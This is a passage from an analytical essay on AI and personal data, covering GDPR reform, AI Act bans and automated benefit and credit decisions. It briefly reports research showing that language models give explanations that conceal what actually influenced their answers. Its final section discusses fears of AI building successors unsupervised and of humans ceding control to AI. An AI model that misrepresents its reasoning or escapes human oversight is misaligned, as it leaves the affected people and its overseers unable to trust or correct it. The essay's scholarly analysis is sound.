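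The opposite worry is that norms drift. If companies train AI on users' posts for long enough, users will come to expect it, and what began as a breach will look normal. We saw the same problem with opinion surveys, where people who are resigned to a practice can appear to approve of it. The theory avoids this problem only if people keep asking whether a new practice is good, as well as whether it is usual.

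In the second hard case, a traveller lets an AI assistant read her mail to find her bookings. The inbox also contains a doctor's note stating that she may fly after an operation but must not lift luggage.

| What the assistant does | Who learns of the operation | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a direct flight and help with bags, and tells only her | Nobody new, provided the supplier keeps no copy | Acceptable, though it may startle her |
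| Tells the airline that she needs help with luggage | The airline learns of the need, not the operation | Acceptable if she agrees first |
| Attaches the note to a hotel booking | The hotel | A breach, because the hotel has no use for it |
| Stores "recent surgery" and later uses it when she looks for insurance | The supplier, and perhaps an insurer | A serious breach that she may never notice |

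In all four rows the assistant reads the same note from the same inbox, so a permission that only covers reading mail applies equally to all of them. A useful rule also has to limit where the information goes and for what task. Such a rule is hard to write because, although contextual integrity identifies which features of a flow to examine, the writer still has to know the norms of medicine, travel and insurance, and people disagree about them.

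### Data protection law, step by step

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, turns some of these ideas into duties for the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data.

Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a controller must state its purpose when it collects data and may normally reuse the data only for a compatible purpose. Compatibility depends on how closely the two purposes are related, what people could expect, how the reuse might affect them, how the controller protects them and how sensitive the data is. Of all the GDPR's rules, this one is closest to contextual integrity. Selling forum posts to a chatbot developer, for example, is much further from the forum's original purpose than using them to detect spam.

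Data minimisation means that a controller may use only the personal data its purpose requires. This is fairly easy to apply to a system in use. For example, a yearly income figure can replace a search of claimants' bank transactions. It is harder to apply to training, because more data often makes a model better and it is not obvious when a developer has enough. A developer can at least test whether the model performs as well without names, or with half the records.

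**Special categories.** The GDPR forbids the use of some data unless a specific exception applies. This covers health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data that identifies someone. The exceptions include explicit consent and information that people have clearly made public about themselves. Neither helps with a blog post that mentions a colleague's cancer, and a large collection of web pages will contain many such posts. (The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions, which is a limit on decision-making power.)

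Using even ordinary personal data requires one of six legal grounds, such as consent. Companies that train models usually rely on another ground, "legitimate interest", because they can't easily ask millions of strangers for consent. The benefits office could not use that ground for its official tasks because it is a public authority, so it would need a basis in law instead.

Legitimate interest has three conditions, and a controller has to meet all of them and prove it:

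1. It pursues a legitimate interest of its own or of a third party. The interest has to be lawful, real and present rather than speculative, and precisely described.
2. The processing is necessary for that interest, so that no suitable alternative would intrude less.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

The scholars on the European Law Blog stress that each step depends on the one before. If a company says only that it wants "to improve its products", its interest is too vague for anyone to test whether a given set of data is necessary for it, or to weigh it against people's rights.

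Meta's plan to train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU tested these conditions. A German consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it. In May 2025 the court refused in summary proceedings, which involve a quick review rather than a full trial. It accepted that developing AI was a legitimate aim and found no equally effective method that was less intrusive. When balancing the interests involved, it gave weight to the fact that Meta used only posts visible to everyone and that users could object. This reasoning is less convincing for someone who has no account but appears in a friend's photo, and who may never learn that the photo was used.

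### Article 88 bis and the Digital Omnibus

The EU is considering whether to write this ground for AI into the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. One of them, Article 88c, would have stated that companies may rely on legitimate interest to process personal data for developing and operating AI.

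The proposal then went to the Council, where ministers from the member states negotiate. In February 2026 a compromise text kept the article. By April the governments had turned against it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, though Agence Europe reports that the EU's own data protection bodies had favoured the article if it came with safeguards. In May the Council's presidency moved the idea to a recital, an explanatory passage that accompanies an EU law. Ireland took over the presidency in July and in September restored the provision as Article 88 bis.

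On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification of data protection, privacy and cybersecurity reporting. According to ilSoftware.it, the new article would let developers and operators of AI rely on legitimate interest, but developing or operating AI would not in itself count as one. A company would still have to explain its specific purpose, why it needs the data and how it has considered people's rights.

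The Council's version gives people a weaker right to object than the Commission's. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right, like the existing right to refuse direct marketing. The Council refers instead to the GDPR's ordinary right, under which people have to give reasons related to their own situation and a company can continue if it shows compelling grounds. The difference is considerable for a person who simply doesn't want her posts in a chatbot.

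The package would also let companies process some sensitive data when they develop and operate AI. This exception concerns data that remains in a collection. The Council excludes sensitive data that people give to a system while using it, such as what a user tells a chatbot about her depression. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) notes that the Council added safeguards to the exception.

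#### The case for the article

*Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), by the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, counts the legitimate interest clause among the package's gains because it would remove legal uncertainty that has held back AI development in Europe. The EDPB already accepts that AI developers can rely on legitimate interest in some circumstances, but has said so only in an opinion. A clear statement in the law would most help small companies without large legal departments.

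Supporters also argue that the matter should be settled in an article of the law, not left in a recital. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) explains that recitals can influence how courts read a law but don't bind anyone in the way its articles do. A company planning to invest heavily in a model would therefore have good reason to prefer an article.

However, the clause may not provide much certainty. If every company must still pass the three-part test, most of the doubt is about necessity and balancing, and the article doesn't change either requirement.

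#### The objections

The harshest criticism comes from noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. Its *AI* (2026), published two days after the vote, argues that AI companies' use of personal data would become lawful almost automatically, including the use of decades-old chats and posts and of data about people who were never their customers. Schrems calls this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The group adds that the safeguards in the text, the right to object and a duty to take protective measures, apply to all processing anyway.

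The point about safeguards is correct, but the claim that processing would become automatically lawful is hard to reconcile with the provision that AI work is not a legitimate interest in itself. Schrems has a stronger argument when he asks why the law should favour one technology. He complains in Cybernews' *EU AI data plan could open Europeans’ data to Big Tech* that something illegal in a spreadsheet would become legal with an AI agent. This also overstates the effect, but he has identified what is odd about the article, which gives a tool its own clause although the GDPR elsewhere judges processing by its purpose.

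Legal scholars on the European Law Blog develop this objection more carefully. They accept that the three-part test would formally remain, but worry that lawmakers would answer part of it in advance for a huge and varied group of activities. This favourable start could then influence how regulators and courts judge necessity and balance. They consider the Council's version an improvement but note that its most useful clarification is in a recital.

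They also criticise Article 88 bis for treating development and operation together. Someone whose old post went into a training set and someone who types a question into a chatbot today have different expectations and face different risks. The limit that protects what users tell a chatbot applies to the sensitive-data exception, but Article 88 bis has no equivalent for ordinary personal data. Lawmakers could get the benefits of a clear rule with less risk by writing separate clauses for training and use.

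Others object that easier reuse would harm competition because it would most help companies that run large social networks and email services, which hold archives that a new European firm could not collect. EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, also criticises the link between large-scale model development and legitimate interest. TechCentral.ie's *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* reports opposition within industry too. In a survey of 114 senior compliance staff in Irish financial firms, 64% opposed the proposal and 20% supported it. The sample is small and comes from one country and industry, but the clause is supposed to make these respondents' work easier.

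#### Access to one's own records

The package would also affect people's ability to find out what data a system has used. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to give drivers specified personal data and information about certain automated decisions. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes how the researchers Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases, including these. They concluded that drivers could find it harder to obtain this information, because a company might refuse a request on the ground that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute.

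The Council's position may be less severe. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a company could refuse a request as excessive if it can show an "abusive intention", for example when someone sends many near-identical requests only to cause harm. A driver who wants to know why the app stopped giving him work has no such intention.

#### Where the file stands

Companies must still follow the GDPR as it is, because Article 88 bis is not law. The European Parliament has yet to adopt its own position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects it to do so in February 2027. Parliament, the Council and the Commission will then negotiate a final text. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but noyb counts Germany among the position's supporters.

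The outcome in Parliament is uncertain. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports the group's assessment that most members of the centre-right European People's Party tend to favour looser digital rules, centre-left members want to keep the current ones, and far-right groups increasingly oppose the changes. If the article passes, opponents may ask the EU's Court of Justice to strike it down, as the court has done with earlier laws on data retention and transfers to the US.

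### Data practices the EU AI Act forbids

While the GDPR mostly sets conditions for data use, the EU AI Act prohibits some practices outright. Several of these bans, in force since February 2025, concern data.

- **Face databases.** Nobody may build or expand a facial recognition database by collecting face pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. The American company Clearview AI had built one with billions of pictures, and in 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million under the GDPR.
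- **Emotions at work and school.** Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons.
- **Sensitive traits from biometrics.** It is illegal to sort individuals by biometric data in order to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation.
- **Social scoring.** Nobody may rate people over time on their behaviour or personality if the score leads to unjustified bad treatment, or to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.
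- **Crime prediction from profiles.** AI may not assess the risk that someone will commit a crime solely on the basis of profiling or personality traits.
- **Live identification by police.** Police may not use AI to identify people at a distance in public places in real time, apart from narrow exceptions such as the search for a missing person.

Only the ban on face databases is mainly about data collection. The others concern what a system infers or what happens to people as a result. Part of the social scoring ban is very close to contextual integrity, since it applies when data from one part of life counts against someone in another. Under this rule, a benefits office would find it hard to defend cutting a claimant's payments for being rude in a public library.

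The bans are narrow, however. The emotion ban stops an employer from using a camera to detect that a worker is angry, but it doesn't cover software that looks for anger in her typed messages, because these are not biometric data. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the EU amended the Act in June 2026 but kept its main provisions, and Parliament also backed a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people.

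### Why a list of permitted sources is not enough

Even if a society agrees on which files a system may open, the system can infer facts that none of them contains, as when the benefits assistant reported probable undeclared work. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel showed this in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), using simple statistics to predict personal traits from the Facebook "likes" of 58,000 volunteers. Given one gay man and one heterosexual man, their model could tell which was which 88% of the time, even though few of the gay men had liked pages that obviously suggested they were gay.

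Language models make such guesses easier, because nobody has to build a special statistical model first. For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave language models public comments by real Reddit users and asked them to infer details such as the writers' location, income and sex, which the writers had mostly not stated. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. A rule that allowed the system to read public posts would not have prevented these inferences.

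EU law partly covers inferred facts. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner, as a Lithuanian rule required, can reveal the official's sexual orientation, so the stricter rules for sensitive data apply. The ruling protects people well in that case but is hard to apply widely. If all data from which someone could infer a sensitive fact counted as sensitive, shopping lists, first names and travel histories would qualify, and almost no system could operate lawfully.

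Regulating the inference is more workable. The benefits assistant might need to check a rent payment in a bank statement, where it would unavoidably also see a payment to a dialysis clinic. A rule could forbid it to draw, record or pass on conclusions about health. The AI Act's bans on inferring emotions and sensitive traits already work this way. But outsiders find it harder to check what a system concluded than which file it opened, so such a rule depends on good records and on tests for forbidden conclusions.

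Combining files can also create a privacy problem, even when neither file reveals much alone. In the late 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the Massachusetts governor's medical records in hospital data with the names removed. She matched the records to a public voter list using postcode, birth date and sex. She estimated that those three details were enough to single out 87% of Americans; Philippe Golle later recalculated the share as 63%.

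An AI agent with access to a person's whole digital life can constantly infer private facts by combining data from different sources. A calendar entry might read "Thursday, 3 pm, Dr K", a map might show the address of a fertility clinic, and a bank statement might show a large payment on Friday. Together, these suggest that the person is having fertility treatment. The user may have granted each permission for a good reason, on a different day, without considering what the combined data could reveal. It therefore makes sense to limit which data an agent may combine as well as which sources it may read, for instance by having it forget what it read for one task before it starts another.

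The same issue complicates the Digital Omnibus. The Council would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data but add an article on pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name. In line with a court ruling, the same data could be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for an independent recipient with no reasonably likely means of identifying anyone. Critics cited by The Paypers fear that companies would largely judge for themselves whether their data counts as personal. The principle is sound, since a list of codes is harmless in the hands of someone who can't decipher it. But whether a recipient can identify people depends on what other data it has, and Sweeney did so with just a voter list.

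### Can software predict what people would share?

If permission depends on the recipient, the task and the combination of data, as well as the source, a busy agent will need more decisions than a person would want to make one by one. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested whether software could learn a person's preferences and make most of these decisions for them.

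Researchers recruited 205 people in the US and asked them to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. The researchers had prepared 65 requests a user might make, in eight areas such as travel, health and finance, involving 21 software tools. Each participant answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool. The possible answers were "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" and "never share". A quarter of the questions included data the tool didn't need, and the researchers warned participants to watch for this.

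Almost all participants (97%) still shared unnecessary data at least once, and none made the appropriate choice every time. When they mistakenly believed that a tool needed the data, they shared it about 78% of the time. They also withheld data that a task required, refusing about 46% of requests for a social security number. A system that asks for consent at every step will therefore collect many consents that people would not give if they understood the request.

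People's answers depended on the setting, as contextual integrity would predict. They chose "always share" for 56% of entertainment requests but 22% of financial ones. Within travel, they chose it for 33% of requests from a booking tool but only 18% of those involving cloud storage, where the assistant would fetch documents such as passport scans. They often let it have these documents, but wanted it to ask first.

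Wu and colleagues then built a prediction system from two parts. A language model received a person's earlier decisions, along with their age group, education and attitudes to privacy, and a second program looked for people who had made similar choices, as online shops do to recommend products. The system matched people's own decisions 85.1% of the time. When it answered only if highly confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it answered just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user.

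About 69% of the decisions in the test were "always share", so a program that approved everything would have scored about 69%. The system scored 66.9% without any record of a person's earlier choices, and about 11 percentage points more when it had their answers to one to four earlier requests. The researchers left out every "ask me next time" answer, so they tested the system only where people had firm views.

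Wrongly sharing data is more serious than wrongly withholding it. A smart-home tool that doesn't get the right information is a nuisance, but a passport number sent to the wrong company can't be taken back. The system would have shared 15.2% of the data people had refused to share.

A high accuracy score also only means that the system imitates its user. If she tends to share more than a task requires, an accurate assistant will learn to do the same, faster and without asking a question that might have made her think. Data minimisation therefore has to apply before any prediction, so that a tool doesn't receive data it doesn't need, even if the user would have allowed it.

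The system was also least reliable with some of the data people would most want to protect. It correctly predicted every decision about hobbies and fitness goals, but only 64% of those about employment details and 59% of those about payment details. Wu and colleagues suggest that an assistant should handle routine cases and ask the user when unsure. At their strictest setting, the assistant would still ask about roughly three requests in four.

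## How much power to decide an AI system may hold

An AI assistant that reads only the files it needs can still have too much influence over a claim. The office may treat its conclusion as a note to the caseworker, as the outcome itself, or as something in between, and where it falls in that range matters a great deal to the claimant.

### Four degrees of decision-making power

A refusal in the benefits office could come about in any of these ways.

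| Degree | What the assistant does | What happens if no person does anything |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Adds up the claimant's income and lists missing documents | The claim waits |
| Recommending | Proposes a refusal and gives grounds | The claim waits |
| Deciding unless overruled | Issues a refusal that takes effect after ten days unless a caseworker stops it | The claimant gets no money |
| Deciding finally | Issues a refusal that nobody in the office can reopen | The claimant gets no money and has to go to court |

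An overworked caseworker in a benefits office delays a claim if the AI assistant only informs or recommends, but lets a refusal through without looking at it if the assistant decides unless overruled. Since a delay also hurts someone who can't pay the rent, the office might let the assistant grant claims unless overruled but only recommend refusals. Taxpayers would then pay for more mistaken payments.

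Courts can review most official decisions, so even a "final" one can usually be changed. But a claimant who would have to sue over €300 in practice has to accept a refusal.

These degrees describe the office's rules, but a system may have more power than the rules give it. Staff may sign whatever it recommends. Its summary may leave out the letter that explains a gap in someone's income, so that the caseworker decides without a crucial fact. It may also select whose file an investigator opens, which affects people before anyone makes a decision.

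### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores, which estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

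A German court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether SCHUFA's credit score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. That article covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice held that the score was such a decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The effect was significant because, according to the German court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

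The judges also considered what would follow if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

The ruling depends on how banks used the score, as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses. If a lender gave the same score little weight, calculating it might not count as a decision.

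However, agreement between the score and the lending decision is imperfect evidence of the system's power. A clerk who studied every application independently might also refuse nearly everyone with a poor score, because poor scores and unpaid bills go together. A better test would be whether the clerk notices when a poor score is wrong and lends the money anyway.

### Article 22 and the right to an explanation

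Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions. The judges in the SCHUFA case treated this as a ban in principle, so it protects even people who don't know about it. An organisation may still decide automatically in three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

Even when automated decisions are allowed, the person affected must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 22 lists these rights for decisions based on a contract or consent, and the judges held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide them too. Automated decisions may use sensitive data, such as health records, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

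The benefits office has no contract with the claimant and can't rely on her consent, so it would need a statute.

People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had made and didn't adequately explain. Dun & Bradstreet Austria must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of his data it used and how, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) on case C-203/22.

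Handing over the algorithm is not enough, since few people could understand it. The judges suggested telling people how much different data would have changed the result. For example, the office might tell a claimant that she would have qualified if her recorded income had been €80 a month lower. She can then check her payslips and find that the office counted one twice.

If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically exclude access when a trade secret is at stake.

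### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025 proposed rewording Article 22 to state when organisations may take automated decisions, rather than giving people a right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions would remain, but a company could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. A bank that calls automated lending "necessary" would no longer have to answer the objection that its clerks can assess loans.

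AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to move away from the general ban on automated decisions and make them easier. The rewording alone would change little, because an organisation that no exception covers would break the law under either version. The broader contract exception would matter more, especially for loans, insurance and jobs.

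The governments seem to have rejected the change, though it could still appear in the final law. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise in the Council that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. The law firm Lewis Silkin doesn't list Article 22 among the GDPR changes in its summary of the position the Council agreed in October.

### Britain and California

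The UK has relaxed its rules on automated decisions further than the Commission proposed for the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general ban in the British version of the GDPR, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now take significant decisions automatically if they tell people about them and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Such decisions remain banned, with exceptions, if they use sensitive data.

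California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must tell people before using it, explain on request how the system reached its result, and normally let people opt out, although a business may offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead.

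| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Ban with three exceptions | Permission with safeguards, except for sensitive data | Permission with notice, and an opt-out or appeal |
| Decisions covered | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | Lending, housing, education, work and healthcare |
| When the rules don't apply | The decision is not solely automated | A person has meaningful involvement | A person understands the output, reviews it with other information and can change the decision |
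| Public offices | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

An early draft of California's rules also covered systems whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, which would have included many scores. The regulator dropped this provision in 2025. A hiring score that nearly always determines who gets an interview can therefore fall outside the California rules if a qualified manager really reviews each case. By contrast, the main question under the SCHUFA ruling would be how much the score influences the decision.

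All three systems depend on organisations recognising when their decisions are automated. In March 2026 the UK's data protection regulator reported on its contacts with more than 30 employers. Most did not realise they were making solely automated decisions without the required safeguards.

### The case for letting a system decide

The argument for delegation is strongest when it starts from the claimant's interests:

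1. An office owes claimants correct and prompt decisions under rules that apply to everyone.
2. For some decisions, a system is right more often than officials, treats similar cases alike, and is faster and cheaper.
3. The office should use the procedure that better provides what it owes people, unless the other one has some value that makes up for the difference.
4. Human judgement has no such value in these decisions.
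5. So the office should let the system decide them.

There is good evidence for the claims about accuracy and consistency. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' judgements with predictions from formulas in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts did substantially better in only a few studies. Human decisions can also be very inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that a Colombian asylum seeker in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building.

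These results don't cover every kind of decision. Researchers can check a prediction against what happened later, but they can't do this for a judgment about whether two flatmates "live as a couple" under benefits law. If officials disagree about the rule, a system that agrees with most of them may only be repeating a common mistake.

A system that applies rules consistently also repeats its mistakes, so a fault can harm everyone it judges, whereas a caseworker who misreads a rule harms only her own claimants. The system's error is easier to repair, because a programmer can correct it everywhere at once while retraining 500 caseworkers takes years, but only if somebody discovers the error and has a reason to fix it. The office may not look very hard, because it keeps the savings from automation while claimants bear most of the harm from wrong refusals.

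### Who answers for a mistake

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it to some degree.
2. Neither the makers nor the operators of a learning system can sufficiently foresee or control what it does.
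3. The system itself cannot be responsible.
4. So for some harms, no one is responsible.

The usual reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even when they can't foresee its result. A dog's owner, for example, pays for a bite they didn't predict. Similarly, an office that lets an AI assistant decide claims chooses to accept an error rate, and the law can make it liable for every error.

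Compensation resolves only part of the complaint, however. A claimant may also want someone who can admit that the refusal was wrong, explain why it happened and face consequences if they were careless. Large offices without AI often lack such a person too, because many people each do a small part of the work. Automation makes this worse when it adds a supplier whose engineers never see a claimant. The best remedy is to name, before the system starts, an official who is accountable for it and has the power to stop it.

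### Reasons that a claimant can dispute

Another objection is that an office owes people the actual reasons for refusing their claims, so that they can challenge a wrong fact or a misapplied rule. If nobody can say why a system refused a claim, the office cannot give those reasons. It should therefore not let that system decide, even if the system is usually right.

Defenders of AI decision-making can point out that officials don't always know their own motives either, and may write down respectable reasons for a decision they made on a hunch. But a claimant can question an official, and a tribunal can compare the stated reasons with how the official treated similar cases. Tribunals could compare an AI system's decisions even more easily, since they could rerun it with one fact changed.

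LLMs complicate this reply because they write fluent reasons for whatever they produce. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested older models by giving them sample questions whose right answer was always option A. This pushed the models towards A on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the influence. A refusal letter from an LLM may therefore give legally sound reasons that had no part in the result.

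For many benefits decisions the problem is avoidable, because ordinary software can apply a fixed income limit and print the exact rule and figures it used. The objection applies more strongly to systems that estimate whether a claimant is honest or likely to find work, because they can't simply apply a written rule.

### Good results without authority

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, makes an argument that would apply to a system with no errors at all. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, defines power over people as the ability to significantly affect their interests, their options, or their beliefs and desires. Power matters more when its effects are stronger, reach more areas of a person's life and lie in fewer hands. AI tends to increase all three. His argument has four main steps:

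1. Organisations that use AI to allocate benefits, set options or select information exercise power over people.
2. Power over people raises objections however well its holders use it, because it can limit individual freedom, make people unequal and take shared decisions away from the community.
3. Good results may outweigh these objections, but can't fully answer them.
4. A full answer requires that the right people exercise the power, in the right way and for good ends.

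"In the right way" means, among other things, treating like cases alike, giving reasons that people can understand, and allowing challenges and review. "The right people" are those with authority to govern the institution. When the institution has an important place in the lives of the people it serves, that authority should come from them.

Lazar's example is COVID-19 contact-tracing apps. The apps worked well only if they used a system designed by Google and Apple. The two companies had chosen a design that protected privacy but could not help health workers trace contacts. Lazar argues that public health authorities in democracies should have made this choice, whether or not the companies struck the right balance.

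Critics can point out that nobody elected the caseworker either. Her authority comes from a law that parliament passed and from the office that appointed her under it. Parliament could also authorise an assistant, and Lazar's argument doesn't rule this out. His argument is stronger against decisions hidden in a product. He describes how the chief executive of Northpointe, which sold American courts a tool for predicting reoffending, could influence thousands of bail decisions by choosing one definition of fairness over another. If the supplier of a benefits assistant chooses how much evidence justifies suspicion, it makes policy without authority.

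Lazar's argument faces a harder objection, because he admits that good results can outweigh other considerations. If an unauthorised system would save many lives, his argument may only give us reason to regret using it and to obtain authority as soon as possible. In decisions about benefits and loans, the gains are rarely so large, and there is time to pass a law.

### Robodebt

The Australian government set up Robodebt in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. Its software spread the yearly income in a person's tax office records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

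Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while she received benefits. The calculation spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden A$13,000. The agency demanded money back unless she could produce old payslips to show otherwise.

Before the scheme, staff checked about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, whereas the system at its height sent about 20,000 letters a week. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaged income was unlawful. A federal judge later found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 the Royal Commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might need a new law, and that the proposal put to the cabinet left this out.

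Most of the fault lies with the policy. Officials chose the averaging and made people disprove their debts, and the demands would have been just as unlawful if clerks had calculated them by hand. Automation accounts for much of the scale, because it removed the staff who used to check doubtful cases and made it easy to apply a bad method to hundreds of thousands of people. The software did simple arithmetic as designed, and the people who knew about the legal problem could have stopped the scheme, so there was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described.

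### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back their childcare benefits. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family the whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

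From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a learning algorithm that scored applications for risk and sent those with the highest scores to staff for checking. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that the staff who checked an application received no information about why it had scored highly.

Automation's share of the fault is smaller here than in Robodebt. Officials applied the harsh repayment rule, and the highest administrative court upheld it until 2019. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency, which did not require an algorithm. Without the algorithm, a family with a missing signature would still have lost its allowance if officials had found the error. But the algorithm made low-income parents without a Dutch passport more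 likely to be suspected, and that discrimination was a separate wrong.

The two cases pose problems for both supporters and opponents of delegating decisions. Robodebt was fast, cheap and consistent, but the rule it applied was unlawful. In the Dutch case humans made the final decisions, so requiring human decision-makers would not have protected the parents. Legal authority did not protect them either, because the courts had accepted the repayment rule. In both countries people couldn't effectively dispute the reasons for a demand, which suggests that a working right to contest decisions would have exposed the errors sooner.

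### The dispute over superintelligent AI

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to superintelligent AI, which is AI far more capable than people in almost every field. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. Supporters argue that if AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it that authority is irrational or even unethical. They compare this with self-driving cars, which they say people should use if they are safer than human drivers.

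Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Rival executives took the opposite position without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that losing all control over the future in return for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*.

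Anthropic CEO Amodei said that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and he called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He compared government by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were more efficient. Anthropic added that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Axios stood by its report.

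Amodei distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He favours much of this task automation but wants limits on some of it, for example on AI building its own successors without enough human supervision.

Wang, Altman and Amodei all reject government by AI, so their stated positions are close. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without building their products any differently. The distinction between governing and completing a task is less clear for decisions about other people. Driving a car and choosing which patient gets the last intensive care bed are both life-critical tasks, but only the second allocates something among people with competing claims. By Lazar's standards, a better survival rate would not be enough to justify leaving that choice to AI.

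Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, worries that people will lose control without ever choosing to give it up. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that many in the industry expect AI to take over because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay giving his own views, he argues that if a company's AI systems can do almost everything better without people, human managers only slow the company down, and competition pushes its owners to stop intervening. The owners would keep their formal authority, much as a bank keeps the right to ignore a credit score.

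Governments could require every competitor to have a human decide, which would remove the advantage of leaving decisions to AI. But a company abroad, beyond the reach of the law, could still do without human managers.

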